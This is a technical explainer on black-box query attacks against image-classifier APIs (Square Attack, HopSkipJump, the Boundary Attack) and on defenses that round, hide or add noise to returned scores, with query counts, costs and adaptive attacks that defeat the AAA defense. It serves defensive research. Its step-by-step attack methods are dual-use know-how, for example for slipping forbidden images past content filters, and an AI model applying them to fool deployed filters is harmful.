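# Changing what a model API returns as a defense against query attacks

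## How query attacks work and what an API can change in its answers

In a query attack, the attacker sends chosen inputs to a machine-learning model through its ordinary interface and uses the answers to build an input that the model gets wrong or to train a copy of the model. The attacker needs no access to the model's code, weights or training data. The provider can retrain the model to resist such attacks, monitor queries for suspicious patterns, or change what the API returns. For example, the API can round or hide scores, add random noise, or return scores that mislead the attacker. Changing the answers appeals to providers because it needs little or no retraining. Researchers have tested this defense mostly on image classifiers.

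An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. For each picture it computes one raw number per class, the logit, and converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into confidence scores, which are positive and add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the highest score is the predicted label. An API (application programming interface, which other people's software uses to call the model) may return every score, the scores of the top few classes, or the label alone. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) treats the label alone as the attacker's worst case. But returning less information does not stop an attack by itself. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues fooled the Google Cloud Vision API, a commercial image-recognition service, with limited queries and only partial scores.

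### Adversarial examples and the margin

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the model gives a wrong answer. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, state the definition exactly. Let $f_k(x)$ be the score of class $k$ for image $x$, and $y$ the correct class. Then $\hat{x}$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad \|\hat{x}-x\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad \hat{x}\in[0,1]^d.$$

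In words, the top-scoring class is wrong, the change stays within a limit $\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget, and the result is still a valid picture, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The subscript $p$ specifies the norm used to measure the change. Most experiments use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, under which no colour value of any pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual budget is 0.05, or about 13 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, 8/255 is typical. The $\ell_2$ norm limits the total change instead, so an attacker may alter a few pixels heavily.

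An attacker who holds the weights can compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which small changes to the pixels lower the correct class's score fastest. An outsider cannot compute it, but can watch the scores move as the picture changes. The number to watch is the margin:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{k\neq y} f_k(x)$$

It is the score of the original class minus the highest score among the others, and the attack succeeds when it falls below zero. Until then the label stays the same, and only the margin tells the attacker whether the last change helped. (An attacker who wants one particular wrong class $t$ lowers $\max_{k\neq t} f_k(x) - f_t(x)$ instead. Most of the tests of defenses use the easier, untargeted goal.)

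Attackers can compute the margin from either logits or confidence scores, so returning scores instead of logits protects the provider less than it might seem. The softmax formula above implies that $\log p_y - \log p_k = z_y - z_k$, so anyone who has precise confidence scores also has the differences between logits. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) use this in their attack in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*. On 200 CIFAR-10 images, taking logarithms of the scores cut the average number of queries from 579 to 107, because the logarithm magnifies tiny changes in the scores.

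### Two ways to lower the margin

A score-based attack, meaning a query attack that reads the confidence scores, can estimate the gradient it is unable to compute. The attacker picks a random direction $u$, nudges the image a small distance $\mu$ along it, and compares the two margins:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{m(x+\mu u)-m(x)}{\mu}\,u$$

Suppose the margin is 0.3200 at $x$ and 0.3188 after a step of $\mu = 0.01$ along $u$. The quotient is −0.12, so moving along $u$ lowers the margin at a rate of 0.12 per unit of distance. A single direction gives a poor estimate of the full gradient, so attacks usually average the estimates from several directions, then move the image a short way against the averaged gradient and clip the result back into the perturbation budget. With $n$ directions, each step takes $n+1$ queries.

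In that example, the scores differ only in the third decimal place. A larger $\mu$ would produce larger differences that are harder to hide, but it would also make the slope estimate less accurate, because the slope changes over the longer distance. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) report that raising $\mu$ from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet increased the failure rate of NES, a gradient-estimating attack from Ilyas and colleagues, from 5.1% to 22.8%. Against any defense that disturbs scores, an attacker can therefore counter small disturbances with a larger $\mu$, but only up to a point.

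Random search dispenses with the gradient. The attacker proposes a random change, queries the changed image, and computes

$$h = m(x+\mu u)-m(x).$$

The attacker keeps the change if $h$ is negative and discards it otherwise. Each trial takes one query, because the attacker already knows the margin of the current best image. The decision depends only on the sign of $h$, not its size.

The scores in this example are invented. The top row shows a service's scores for a photograph of a cat. The attacker then sends three altered versions of the photograph in turn.

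| Image | Cat | Fox | Dog | Margin | Attacker's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.32 | starting point |
| Query 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.19 | keep the change |
| Query 2 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.24 | discard it, return to the image of query 1 |
| Query 3 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.03 | stop: the label is now "fox" |

An API that returned only labels would have answered "cat", "cat", "fox", and the first two answers would have given the attacker no guidance. If the API instead returned scores but shifted them so that query 2 showed a margin of 0.17, the attacker would keep a change that hurt the attack and build the next attempt on it. Defenses that alter scores are designed to cause many such mistakes.

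### Square Attack, the standard test

Most papers on these defenses measure themselves against Square Attack, the random search that Andriushchenko and colleagues published. Its $\ell_\infty$ version runs as follows.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.
2. Choose the side length of a square. At the start the square covers 5% of the image, which on a 299-by-299 picture means a side of about 67 pixels.
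3. Place the square at a random position. For each colour channel, add either $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ to every pixel inside it, then clip the result so that the total change stays within $\epsilon$ and the pixel values stay valid.
4. Query the model. Keep the square if the margin fell, and otherwise drop it.
5. Repeat until the label changes or the query budget, the largest number of queries allowed per image, runs out. With a budget of 10,000, the area of the square halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 rounds, down to a side of about 4 pixels in the same picture.

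The third stage doubles the step so that a pixel at $-\epsilon$ jumps to $+\epsilon$, while one already at $+\epsilon$ goes past the limit and is brought back to it. This keeps nearly every pixel shifted by the full allowed amount throughout the attack. The attack changes pixels in squares because convolutional networks, the older standard design for image models, process a picture through small square filters, and a solid patch of one shift disturbs those filters more than scattered pixels do. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares of uniform shift and 401 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels independently. On another network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the opening stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

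Recent papers have repeated the measurement on undefended models, with different budgets. Krone and colleagues proposed a rival attack, not a defense. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) each proposed a defense and used the measurement as its baseline.

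| Source | Model and images | $\epsilon$ | Query budget | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Inception v3, ImageNet | 0.05 | 10,000 | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |
| Krone and colleagues | Inception v3, ImageNet | 0.05 | 10,000 | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| Krone and colleagues | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.05 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| Krone and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10,000 | 100% | 147 | 67 |
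| Dashtbani and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.05 | 10,000 | 100% | 74 | not given |
| Dashtbani and colleagues | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 100% | 261 | not given |
| Fu and colleagues | WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.05 | 2,500 | 98.4% | not given | not given |
| Fu and colleagues | MaxViT-T, ImageNet | 0.05 | 2,500 | 84.9% | not given | not given |
| Javeri and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 99.4% | 112 | not given |

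(Fu and colleagues report the accuracy that remains after the attack, and the table shows 100% minus that figure.) NES needed 1,406 queries on average against the same ResNet-50 that Square Attack fooled in 74. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a newer design without the convolutional filters. Krone and colleagues suspect that the stripes work less well against it, which would explain the higher median.

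A few hard images raise the average query count. On Inception v3, Krone and colleagues found that Square Attack needed an average of 2,779 queries for the hardest 5% of images, and these images took more than half of all the queries. The other images need far fewer, so a simple cap on queries does little to protect an undefended model. With a limit of 1,000 queries per image, Javeri and colleagues still broke 97.9% of the images on ViT-B/16. But queries to a commercial API normally cost money, so a defense that multiplies the number an attacker needs is useful even if it never stops the attack outright.

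### Where a provider can intervene

Between the arrival of an image and the departure of an answer, a provider has four places at which to change something.

- The input. The provider adds a little random noise to each image before the model processes it.
- The inside of the network. The noise goes into the weights or into the intermediate values (features) that one layer passes to the next.
- The scores. The model runs as usual, and a separate step alters the logits or confidence scores before they leave.
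- The amount of detail. The provider rounds the scores, returns only the top few, or returns the label alone.

Noise in the input or inside the network can change the predicted label, because the model then classifies a slightly different picture or runs slightly different computations. Returning less detail doesn't change the label. Whether changing the scores also changes the label depends on the method. Fu and colleagues write that a change made after the model has run preserves the prediction, which is true of methods designed to keep the top class first. For example, multiplying all logits by the same positive number changes the confidence scores but not their order. Adding separate random noise to each logit, however, can swap the two leading classes when their logits are close.

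Dashtbani and colleagues measured how much randomization lowers the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Input noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 (on the 0-to-1 pixel scale) lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and 0.02 lowered it by 2.1. Noise on the features lowered it by 0.2 points and noise on the logits by 2.2. Multiplying the logits by a common random factor did not change it.

Keeping the label intact is good for ordinary users, but it means that a label-only attack, which uses only the predicted class, gets exactly the same answers from the defended model as from the undefended one. Fu et al. and Dashtbani et al. both acknowledge that their defenses do nothing against such attacks. Label-only attacks generally need far more queries, however, which helps the provider.

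### Measuring the attack and the cost to users

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack succeeds within both the perturbation budget and the query budget, and the failure rate is the remaining share. Researchers normally attack only images that the undefended model classified correctly. Two success rates are comparable only when the model and both budgets match.

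Query counts need more caution, because papers average them in two ways. Papers usually average over successful attacks only, as the 2019 Square Attack paper and the Krone, Dashtbani and Javeri papers do. *STROKE* (2026), which covers a different image attack, also includes failed attacks and counts each one at the full query limit.

Depending on the convention, the same defense can seem to lower or raise the number of queries an attack needs. In Dashtbani and colleagues' ImageNet test, random scaling of the logits cut Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 48.5%. The average over successes also fell, from 74 queries to 14, because the attack now succeeded only on the easiest images. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries, the limit, gives an average of about 5,155. Andriushchenko and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their attack succeeded on hard images where its rivals failed,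 which raised its average. When they recomputed their $\ell_2$ results on only the images that every attack had broken, the average for Inception v3 dropped from 1,100 queries to 352.

Clean accuracy, the share of unattacked images that the model classifies correctly, is the most direct measure of a defense's harm to users. Some papers report the share of previously correct images that stay correct, which makes noise look worse because it leaves out the images that noise happens to correct. This probably explains part of why Fu and colleagues report that input noise of 0.01 loses 2.6% of images on WideResNet-50, while Dashtbani and colleagues report a loss of 0.9 points on ResNet-50.

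Users who rely on the scores themselves care about calibration, that is, how well the confidence scores match the actual frequency of correct answers. If a model is right 80% of the time when it reports 0.8, its scores are calibrated at that level. The common summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts the $N$ predictions into bins by confidence and compares, in each bin $b$ with $n_b$ predictions, the share that were correct with the average confidence:

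$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

A perfectly calibrated model has a calibration error of zero. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Dashtbani and colleagues measured an error of 0.027 for an undefended ResNet-18 and 0.045 with input noise of 0.02. They give medicine as an example of where this loss of calibration would matter, because a doctor may act only on a confident prediction. However, calibration error is measured over groups of predictions, so it shows little about how far any single answer has moved. Papers therefore also report the distance between the original list of scores and the one the API returned.

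### Testing against an attacker who knows

An adaptive attack is one redesigned using knowledge of the defense. Keeping the defense secret is weak protection, because the API's answers often reveal it. For example, if an attacker sends the same image twice and the scores differ, the service is adding randomness. The attacker can then repeat each query and average the answers, which is the simplest adaptive attack on noise. Dashtbani and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker knows the defense and its implementation, can repeat queries freely, and lacks only the random number drawn for each answer.

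A 2022 defense called AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers) shows most clearly how much this assumption matters. Within short intervals, its AAA-linear variant returns scores whose margin rises as the true margin falls. In Fu and colleagues' test, WideResNet-50 with this defense still classified 73.4% of the attacked images correctly after the ordinary Square Attack had made 2,500 queries for each. When the attacker instead reversed direction whenever progress stalled, and so began keeping changes that appeared to raise the margin, accuracy fell to 22.2%. The same strategy lowered RegNet-Y's accuracy from 79.9% to 17.5%.

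AAA's designers had already learned of the weakness from a reviewer and replaced the linear variant with a wavy one, AAA-sine, which they considered safe from adaptive attacks. In 2026 Dashtbani and colleagues tried a similar back-and-forth tactic on AAA-sine, using a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, and raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%. The adapted attack needed an average of 2,946 queries per success, compared with 115 for the ordinary version.

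A fair test needs more than one adaptive attack, because a tactic that defeats one defense may be useless against another. Fu and colleagues tried a version of Square Attack that sometimes accepts a worse image to avoid getting stuck, and does so less often as the attack proceeds. Against an undefended WideResNet-50, it left accuracy at 58.1%, while the plain attack left 1.6%. They therefore judge each defense by the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks produced. Even that figure is only an upper limit on the defense's strength, since an attack they did not try may lower accuracy further.

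## Returning less detail: rounded scores, top classes only, labels only

An API can round its scores, return only the top few, or return only the label. Each option removes more of the information that guides a score-based attack than the one before, but they all also remove information that paying customers use.

### Rounding the scores

Suppose a service rounds its scores to two decimals. An attacker makes a small change to an image, and the score of the correct class falls from 0.8731 to 0.8729. The API returns 0.87 both times, so the attacker cannot tell that the change helped. A fall this small changes the returned score only if it crosses a rounding edge, such as 0.875 or 0.865. The edges are 0.01 apart, so a fall of 0.0002 crosses one about 2% of the time, while a fall of 0.01 or more always does.

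When a rounded score changes, it moves in the same direction as the true score, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. The margin can move in the wrong direction, because the attacker computes it from two rounded scores. Suppose scores are rounded to two decimals, and the correct class falls from 0.8735 to 0.8729 while the runner-up falls from 0.0651 to 0.0649. The true margin shrinks from 0.8084 to 0.8080, but the rounded margin grows from 0.80 to 0.81. An attacker can avoid this error by tracking only the correct class's score.

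Attacks that estimate a gradient suffer most, because they rely on small steps. Treat the margin as one number rounded to a grid of spacing $r$. Each reading is then off by at most $r/2$, and the slope estimate from a step of length $\mu$ is off by at most

$$\frac{r}{\mu}.$$

In the earlier example, a step of 0.01 lowered the margin from 0.3200 to 0.3188, a slope of −0.12. Rounded to two decimals, both readings are 0.32, so the estimated slope is zero. With this rounding, the estimate can be wrong by up to 1.0 at $\mu = 0.01$, 0.2 at $\mu = 0.05$ and 0.1 at $\mu = 0.1$, so the attacker needs a step about ten times as long to bring the error below the size of the slope. Longer steps can hurt the attack even without a defense, as the NES attack's higher failure rate at $\mu = 0.05$ showed. Ilyas and colleagues ran NES with a step of 0.001, where even rounding to three decimals would hide the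 change in this example.

Random search works better against rounded scores. Square Attack starts with large squares, which often change the scores by several hundredths. In the invented cat-and-fox example, the attack succeeded even though the scores had only two decimals. Late in the attack, when the squares are small, most comparisons end in ties. Rounding therefore mainly protects images that are hard to attack.

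Rounding also protects images on which the model is very confident. A score of 0.998 becomes 1.00 and stays there until the true score drops below 0.995, so the attacker's first changes all appear to have no effect. The logarithm trick from the previous section stops working too. If a runner-up's score rises from 0.0004 to 0.0006, its logarithm rises by 0.41, but both scores round to 0.00.

An attacker can recover decimals hidden by rounding by sending many copies of an image, adding a little random noise to each. If the copies' true scores fall on both sides of a rounding boundary, the share that rounds up shows roughly where their average lies. When half the answers are 0.87 and half are 0.88, each answer has a standard deviation of 0.005, and the average of $n$ answers has a standard error of $0.005/\sqrt{n}$. Reducing the standard error to 0.0002 takes 625 queries for a single comparison.

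These figures come from arithmetic, and a real attack on a rounded service might do better or worse. Ilyas and colleagues compared full scores, the top score alone and the bare label, but did not test rounding. Rounding to two decimals has little effect on ordinary users. It changes each score, and the average confidence of any group of predictions, by at most 0.005, so calibration barely changes.

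### Returning only the top classes

Returning scores for only the top classes does little against an untargeted attack. As long as the model still gives the right answer, the margin is the top score minus the second one, so an API that returns the top two or more classes reveals the whole margin. If the API returns only the top label and its score, the attacker can still lower that score until the label changes.

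A targeted attacker, who wants one particular wrong class, has a harder time. The target usually isn't on the list for the original photograph, so the attacker has no score to tell whether a change has brought the image closer to that class. Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting with an image of the target class and working toward the original photograph.

1. Take a photograph of the target class, so that the target label appears in the answer from the start. Clip it so that every pixel value lies within 0.5 of the original photograph.
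2. Estimate the gradient of the target's score from 50 queries and take a step that raises the score.
3. Tighten the limit by 0.001, which pulls the picture towards the original.
4. If the target drops off the list, retry with a smaller step. If even the smallest step fails, loosen the limit again and tighten it more slowly from then on.
5. Stop when the limit reaches the perturbation budget of 0.05 and the target is the top label.

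At these settings the tightening alone takes 450 rounds of 50 queries, or 22,500 queries, before any setback.

They tested the method on Inception v3 with ImageNet photographs, each paired with a randomly chosen target class, and compared three levels of access. The last column is calculated from their medians.

| What the API returned | Images | Success rate | Median queries | Multiple of the first row |
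|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 | 1 |
| The top label and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 | 4.3 |
| The top label alone | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million | 234 |

Hiding all scores but the top one made a targeted attack take about four times as many queries and lowered its success rate by less than six points. The researchers used the same method to attack the Google Cloud Vision API, which returned at most ten labels per query, with confidence scores that did not add up to 1 and no published list of classes. Starting from a photograph of a dog, they produced a picture that looked like a group of skiers but that the service labeled "dog" with a score of 91%. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.1, twice the usual budget, and showed only one picture, so the result shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would succeed.

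### Labels alone, and the first attacks on them

The attack in the last row takes 2.7 million queries because it has to estimate the missing score. Ilyas and colleagues sent 50 copies of the current picture, each with a tiny random change, and used the share that kept the target label in place of the target's score. That share is close to 100% when the picture is well inside the target's region and lower when it is near the edge. Each gradient estimate needs 50 of these substitute scores, or 2,500 queries, so the median attack had enough queries for about 1,080 estimates.

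The Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) uses only the model's labels, with no substitute for the score. It starts with an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and makes it gradually more like the original while keeping the label wrong. The attack moves along the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model switches from one class to another.

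In each round, the attacker moves the picture sideways at random, keeping its distance to the original the same, and then moves it slightly towards the original. If the label is still wrong, the attacker keeps the new picture, and otherwise returns to the old one. The attack adjusts the lengths of both steps. Close to a boundary that is flat at the scale of the step, about half of all sideways moves should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary, and the attack shortens them. It shortens the step towards the original in the same way, and has converged when the length of that step approaches zero.

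The Boundary Attack's final images were about as close to the originals as those from attacks that compute gradients directly with full access to the weights. On ResNet-50, the median squared change per pixel was $1.0\times10^{-7}$, against $2.2\times10^{-7}$ for the Carlini and Wagner attack and $0.75\times10^{-7}$ for DeepFool. But the Boundary Attack needed an average of about 1.2 million queries per image, measured on 20 images. An attacker who only wants a change that people won't notice can stop much sooner. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, the image looked like a cat with no visible trace of a dog, but the model still labeled it a Dalmatian.

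The attack also worked on two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognized more than 500 brands and another more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned scores for the classes it identified, but Brendel and colleagues gave the attack only the top name. For a few images, such as the Shell and SAP logos, the changes were as small as on the research models. Most changes were far larger, with a squared change per pixel of $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$, and some left slightly visible noise.

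Label-only attacks also get past defenses that make scores uninformative, because they don't use the scores. Defensive distillation is a training method that, as a side effect, drives a network's confidence scores to almost exactly 0 and 1, much as rounding does for confident images. A simple gradient attack failed completely on two networks trained this way, but the Boundary Attack succeeded on both. Its median squared change to the image was larger than on ordinary networks, by 17% for handwritten digits and by a factor of 2.3 for CIFAR-10.

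### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack wastes queries because it discards every random move that restores the correct label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses those failed moves to estimate the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. Each round of the attack has three parts.

The first step is a binary search between a picture that gets the wrong label and the original, which gets the right one. The label returned for an equal blend of the two shows which half of the line between them contains the boundary. Each further query halves the remaining interval. In the $\ell_2$ version, the search ends when the interval is shorter than $d^{-3/2}$ times its original length, where $d$ is the number of values in the image. This takes 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 picture ($d = 3{,}072$) and 26 for an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels ($d = 150{,}528$).

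Next the attacker estimates the boundary's direction. Write $\phi(x) = 1$ if the model gets $x$ wrong and $\phi(x) = -1$ if it gets $x$ right. The attacker nudges the boundary picture $x$ a tiny distance $\delta$ in $B$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_B$, queries each result, and computes

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl(\phi(x+\delta u_b)-\bar{\phi}\bigr)\,u_b,$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average of the $B$ answers. Directions that lead to the wrong label count positively and the others negatively, so the sum points into the region where the attack succeeds.

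For example, suppose an image has only two pixels and the attacker tries four fixed nudges instead of random ones. Moving up or right gives "fox", which counts as $+1$, and moving down or left gives "cat", the correct label, which counts as $-1$. The average answer is 0. The "fox" nudges contribute $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and the "cat" nudges contribute the same two vectors once their signs are reversed. The total is $(2,2)$, a diagonal direction up and to the right. If all four nudges had given "fox", each answer would equal the average, every term would be zero, and the attacker would have learned nothing. The estimate therefore works only next to the boundary, which is why the binary search has to come first.

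In the last part, the attacker steps along $\hat g$ by the remaining distance to the original divided by $\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the round number. If the model labels the resulting picture correctly, the attacker keeps halving the step until the label is wrong again. The next binary search then moves the picture back towards the original, usually to a point closer than before.

The number of nudges starts at 100 and grows with $\sqrt{t}$, so the direction estimates use most of the queries. On CIFAR-10, the first five rounds take about 840 queries for nudges and 90 for binary searches, so 1,000 queries are enough for roughly five rounds.

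The next table shows the largest change to any pixel value after a given number of queries, as a median over the attacked images. Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images. The usual limits on this change are 0.031 (8/255) for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet.

| Network and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10, any wrong class | Boundary Attack | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.019 |
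| | HopSkipJump | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, any wrong class | Boundary Attack | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, one chosen class | Boundary Attack | 0.615 | 0.596 | 0.326 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

With 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump brought about 70% of its adversarial examples within 8/255 of the original, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach that share. Targeted attacks on ImageNet still required many queries, and even after 20,000 the median change was almost twice the usual limit. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to starting from an arbitrary picture of the target class, which can leave the attack stuck.

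The method relies on consistent answers, because one wrong label during the binary search can put the attacker far from the boundary. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) adapts it to services whose answers vary at random.

HopSkipJump also suggests a better attack on rounded scores than brute averaging. The direction formula needs only an answer that switches between two values, so the switch can be from 0.87 to 0.86 instead of from "cat" to "fox". An attacker could binary-search for the nearest rounding edge, estimate which way the score falls from there, and repeat one edge lower. Rounding to two decimals would leave up to a hundred usable edges between a confident answer and a wrong one. If this works as well at rounding edges as at the decision boundary, a rounded API is at least as useful to an attacker as a label-only one, and usually more useful, because the next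 edge is nearer than the decision boundary.

### How much more a label-only attack costs

Dashtbani and colleagues put the difference at dozens of queries versus thousands. The next table gives a rougher but more specific comparison based on the results so far. The score-based figures are the Square Attack measurements from the previous section, by Krone and colleagues for CIFAR-10 and by Dashtbani and colleagues for ImageNet. The label-only figures come from Chen and colleagues for the first two rows and from Ilyas and colleagues for the third. The ratios are calculated from these figures.

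| Goal and budget | With scores | With labels only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class, 8/255 | Square Attack, median 67 | HopSkipJump, median under 1,000 | under 15 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, any wrong class, 0.05 | Square Attack, average 74 | HopSkipJump, median between 1,000 and 5,000 | 14 to 68 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3, one chosen class, 0.05 | NES, median 11,550 | stand-in scores, median 2.7 million | 234 |

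The true ratio in the second row is probably nearer the lower end, because the median change after 1,000 queries was 0.057 and the budget is 0.05. The first two rows give only an order of magnitude, because they compare different copies of similar networks on different images, and the second also compares an average with a median. The third row is a fair comparison on one network, but it is from 2018, before HopSkipJump.

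Both label-only and score-based attacks have improved since. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran 13 label-only and 16 score-based attacks from 2017 to 2023 on the same ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 0.03 and at most 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks. In the untargeted setting, label-only attacks that search at random, such as RayS, beat those that estimate a gradient, such as HopSkipJump. The ratios above may therefore overstate how much label-only output hinders a well-informed attacker. *ADBA* (2024) describes another way to save queries, in which the attacker compares two directions at the same approximate distance to the boundary instead of measuring each distance exactly.

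The best attack of each kind in the benchmark also used a surrogate, a similar model that the attacker holds and can compute gradients on. CISA was the strongest label-only attack in both untargeted and targeted settings, and MCG was the strongest score-based attack. The attacker gets a direction from the surrogate and corrects it with queries. This makes the attacker less dependent on what the API returns, so hiding scores is less effective against these attacks.

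Changing an API's answers has no effect on attacks that never query it. Zheng and colleagues also tested transfer attacks, which use surrogate models to build an adversarial example that may fool the target as well. The best combination succeeded on 78.5% of images, averaged over 17 ImageNet models. That average overstates how well the attack works on unseen models, because it includes the five models used to build the examples.

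Hiding scores makes a query attack take more queries but doesn't stop it. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer needs roughly ten to seventy times as many. For an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, the increase was more than two hundred times in 2018, and HopSkipJump probably reduced it. Targeted attacks need many queries in any case. Zheng and colleagues allowed them 100,000 queries per image, because with 10,000 most of the attacks failed to produce even one adversarial example.

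The extra queries can cost an attacker little money. Ilyas and colleagues cite a 2018 price from Clarifai of at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, ignoring the first 2,500, 74 queries would cost about 18 cents, 5,000 would cost $12, and 2.7 million would cost $6,480. The time needed can also be short. Google's vision API allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues wrote, enough for 5,000 queries in under three minutes and 2.7 million in 25 hours. An attacker who needs one adversarial example, such as a forbidden image that gets past a filter, would hardly notice a cost of $12, but for a hundred thousand examples the cost would rise from about $18,000 to $1.2 million.

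The extra queries matter more if the provider also limits how many an attacker can make. A cap of 1,000 queries per image barely hinders Square Attack when the API returns scores. Without scores, the same cap would have stopped the attack on more than half of the ResNet-50 images in the HopSkipJump test. Raising the cap to 5,000 removes most of that protection. A cap per image also works only if the provider can recognize thousands of slightly different pictures, possibly sent from several accounts, as one attack.

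### What users lose without scores

Customers use scores to set their own thresholds. A company that screens uploaded photos may want to block only those that score above 0.95 for forbidden content, while a children's service may prefer a threshold of 0.5 and accept more false alarms. A label-only API applies the same threshold to both. The provider could offer a choice of thresholds, but each one adds another decision boundary for an attacker to search along.

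Returning only labels also prevents users from ranking results. Suppose a factory has 10,000 photographs of its products and time to inspect the 200 most likely to show a defect. If the model labels 600 of them "defective" without giving scores, the inspectors must choose 200 of those at random. They also can't tell which of the other photographs the model almost labeled defective.

Returning only labels causes the largest loss in deferral, the practice of sending uncertain cases to a person. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images and gets 900 right. It gives 800 of its answers scores above 0.9, and 776 of those are right, compared with only 124 of the other 200. With scores, the user can send the 200 uncertain images to a person and is left with 24 errors in the rest. With only labels, the user must accept all 100 errors or have a person check every image. Any reasonably calibrated model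 gives a similar pattern. Rounding scores to two decimals would keep nearly all of this benefit, and even a rating of "high" or "low" confidence would keep most of it.

Users could estimate a score as Ilyas and colleagues did, by sending 50 slightly altered copies of each image and counting how many keep the label. But an ordinary user would have to do this for every image, paying 50 times the usual price for an uncalibrated score.

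## Adding random noise to every input

A provider can also return full scores and make them unreliable by adding a little random noise to every pixel of each input. Qin and colleagues call this Random Noise Defense. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, call the same method Small Noise Defense. For an image $x$, the service returns

$$f(x+\nu v),$$

where $v$ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise for every query and $\nu$ sets its size. The usual values of $\nu$ are 0.01 and 0.02 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. At 0.01, about two thirds of the colour values move by less than 2.6 steps out of 255. The defense takes one extra line of code, needs no retraining and adds almost no computing time.

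### How noise spoils a comparison

Score-based attacks work by comparing two nearby images, and the noise differs between the two queries. An attacker who estimates the gradient now computes

$$\hat g = \frac{m(x+\mu u+\nu v_1)-m(x+\nu v_2)}{\mu}\,u,$$

so the difference between the margins contains the effect of the attacker's step $\mu u$ and also the effects of two random shifts, $v_1$ and $v_2$.

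Byun and colleagues measured the size of these random effects. They sent each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images through the model 100 times with $\nu = 0.01$, and the margin varied with an average standard deviation of 0.04. The difference between two such readings has a standard deviation of $0.04\sqrt2$, or about 0.057. In the earlier example, a step of 0.01 lowered the margin by 0.0012, a slope of −0.12. Dividing a random error of 0.057 by the same step gives an error of 5.7 in the slope, almost fifty times the slope itself. (The 0.04 comes from real images and the slope from an invented example, so this only illustrates the mechanism.)

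Random search has the same problem. The attacker keeps a change if

$$h_\nu = m(x+\mu u+\nu v_1)-m(x+\nu v_2)$$

is negative, and the noise can reverse its sign. Large changes survive. In the cat-and-fox example, the first query lowered the margin by 0.13, and with noise of this size the attacker would still judge it correctly 99% of the time. Late in an attack, a useful change may lower the margin by only 0.002, and the attacker would then be right 51% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

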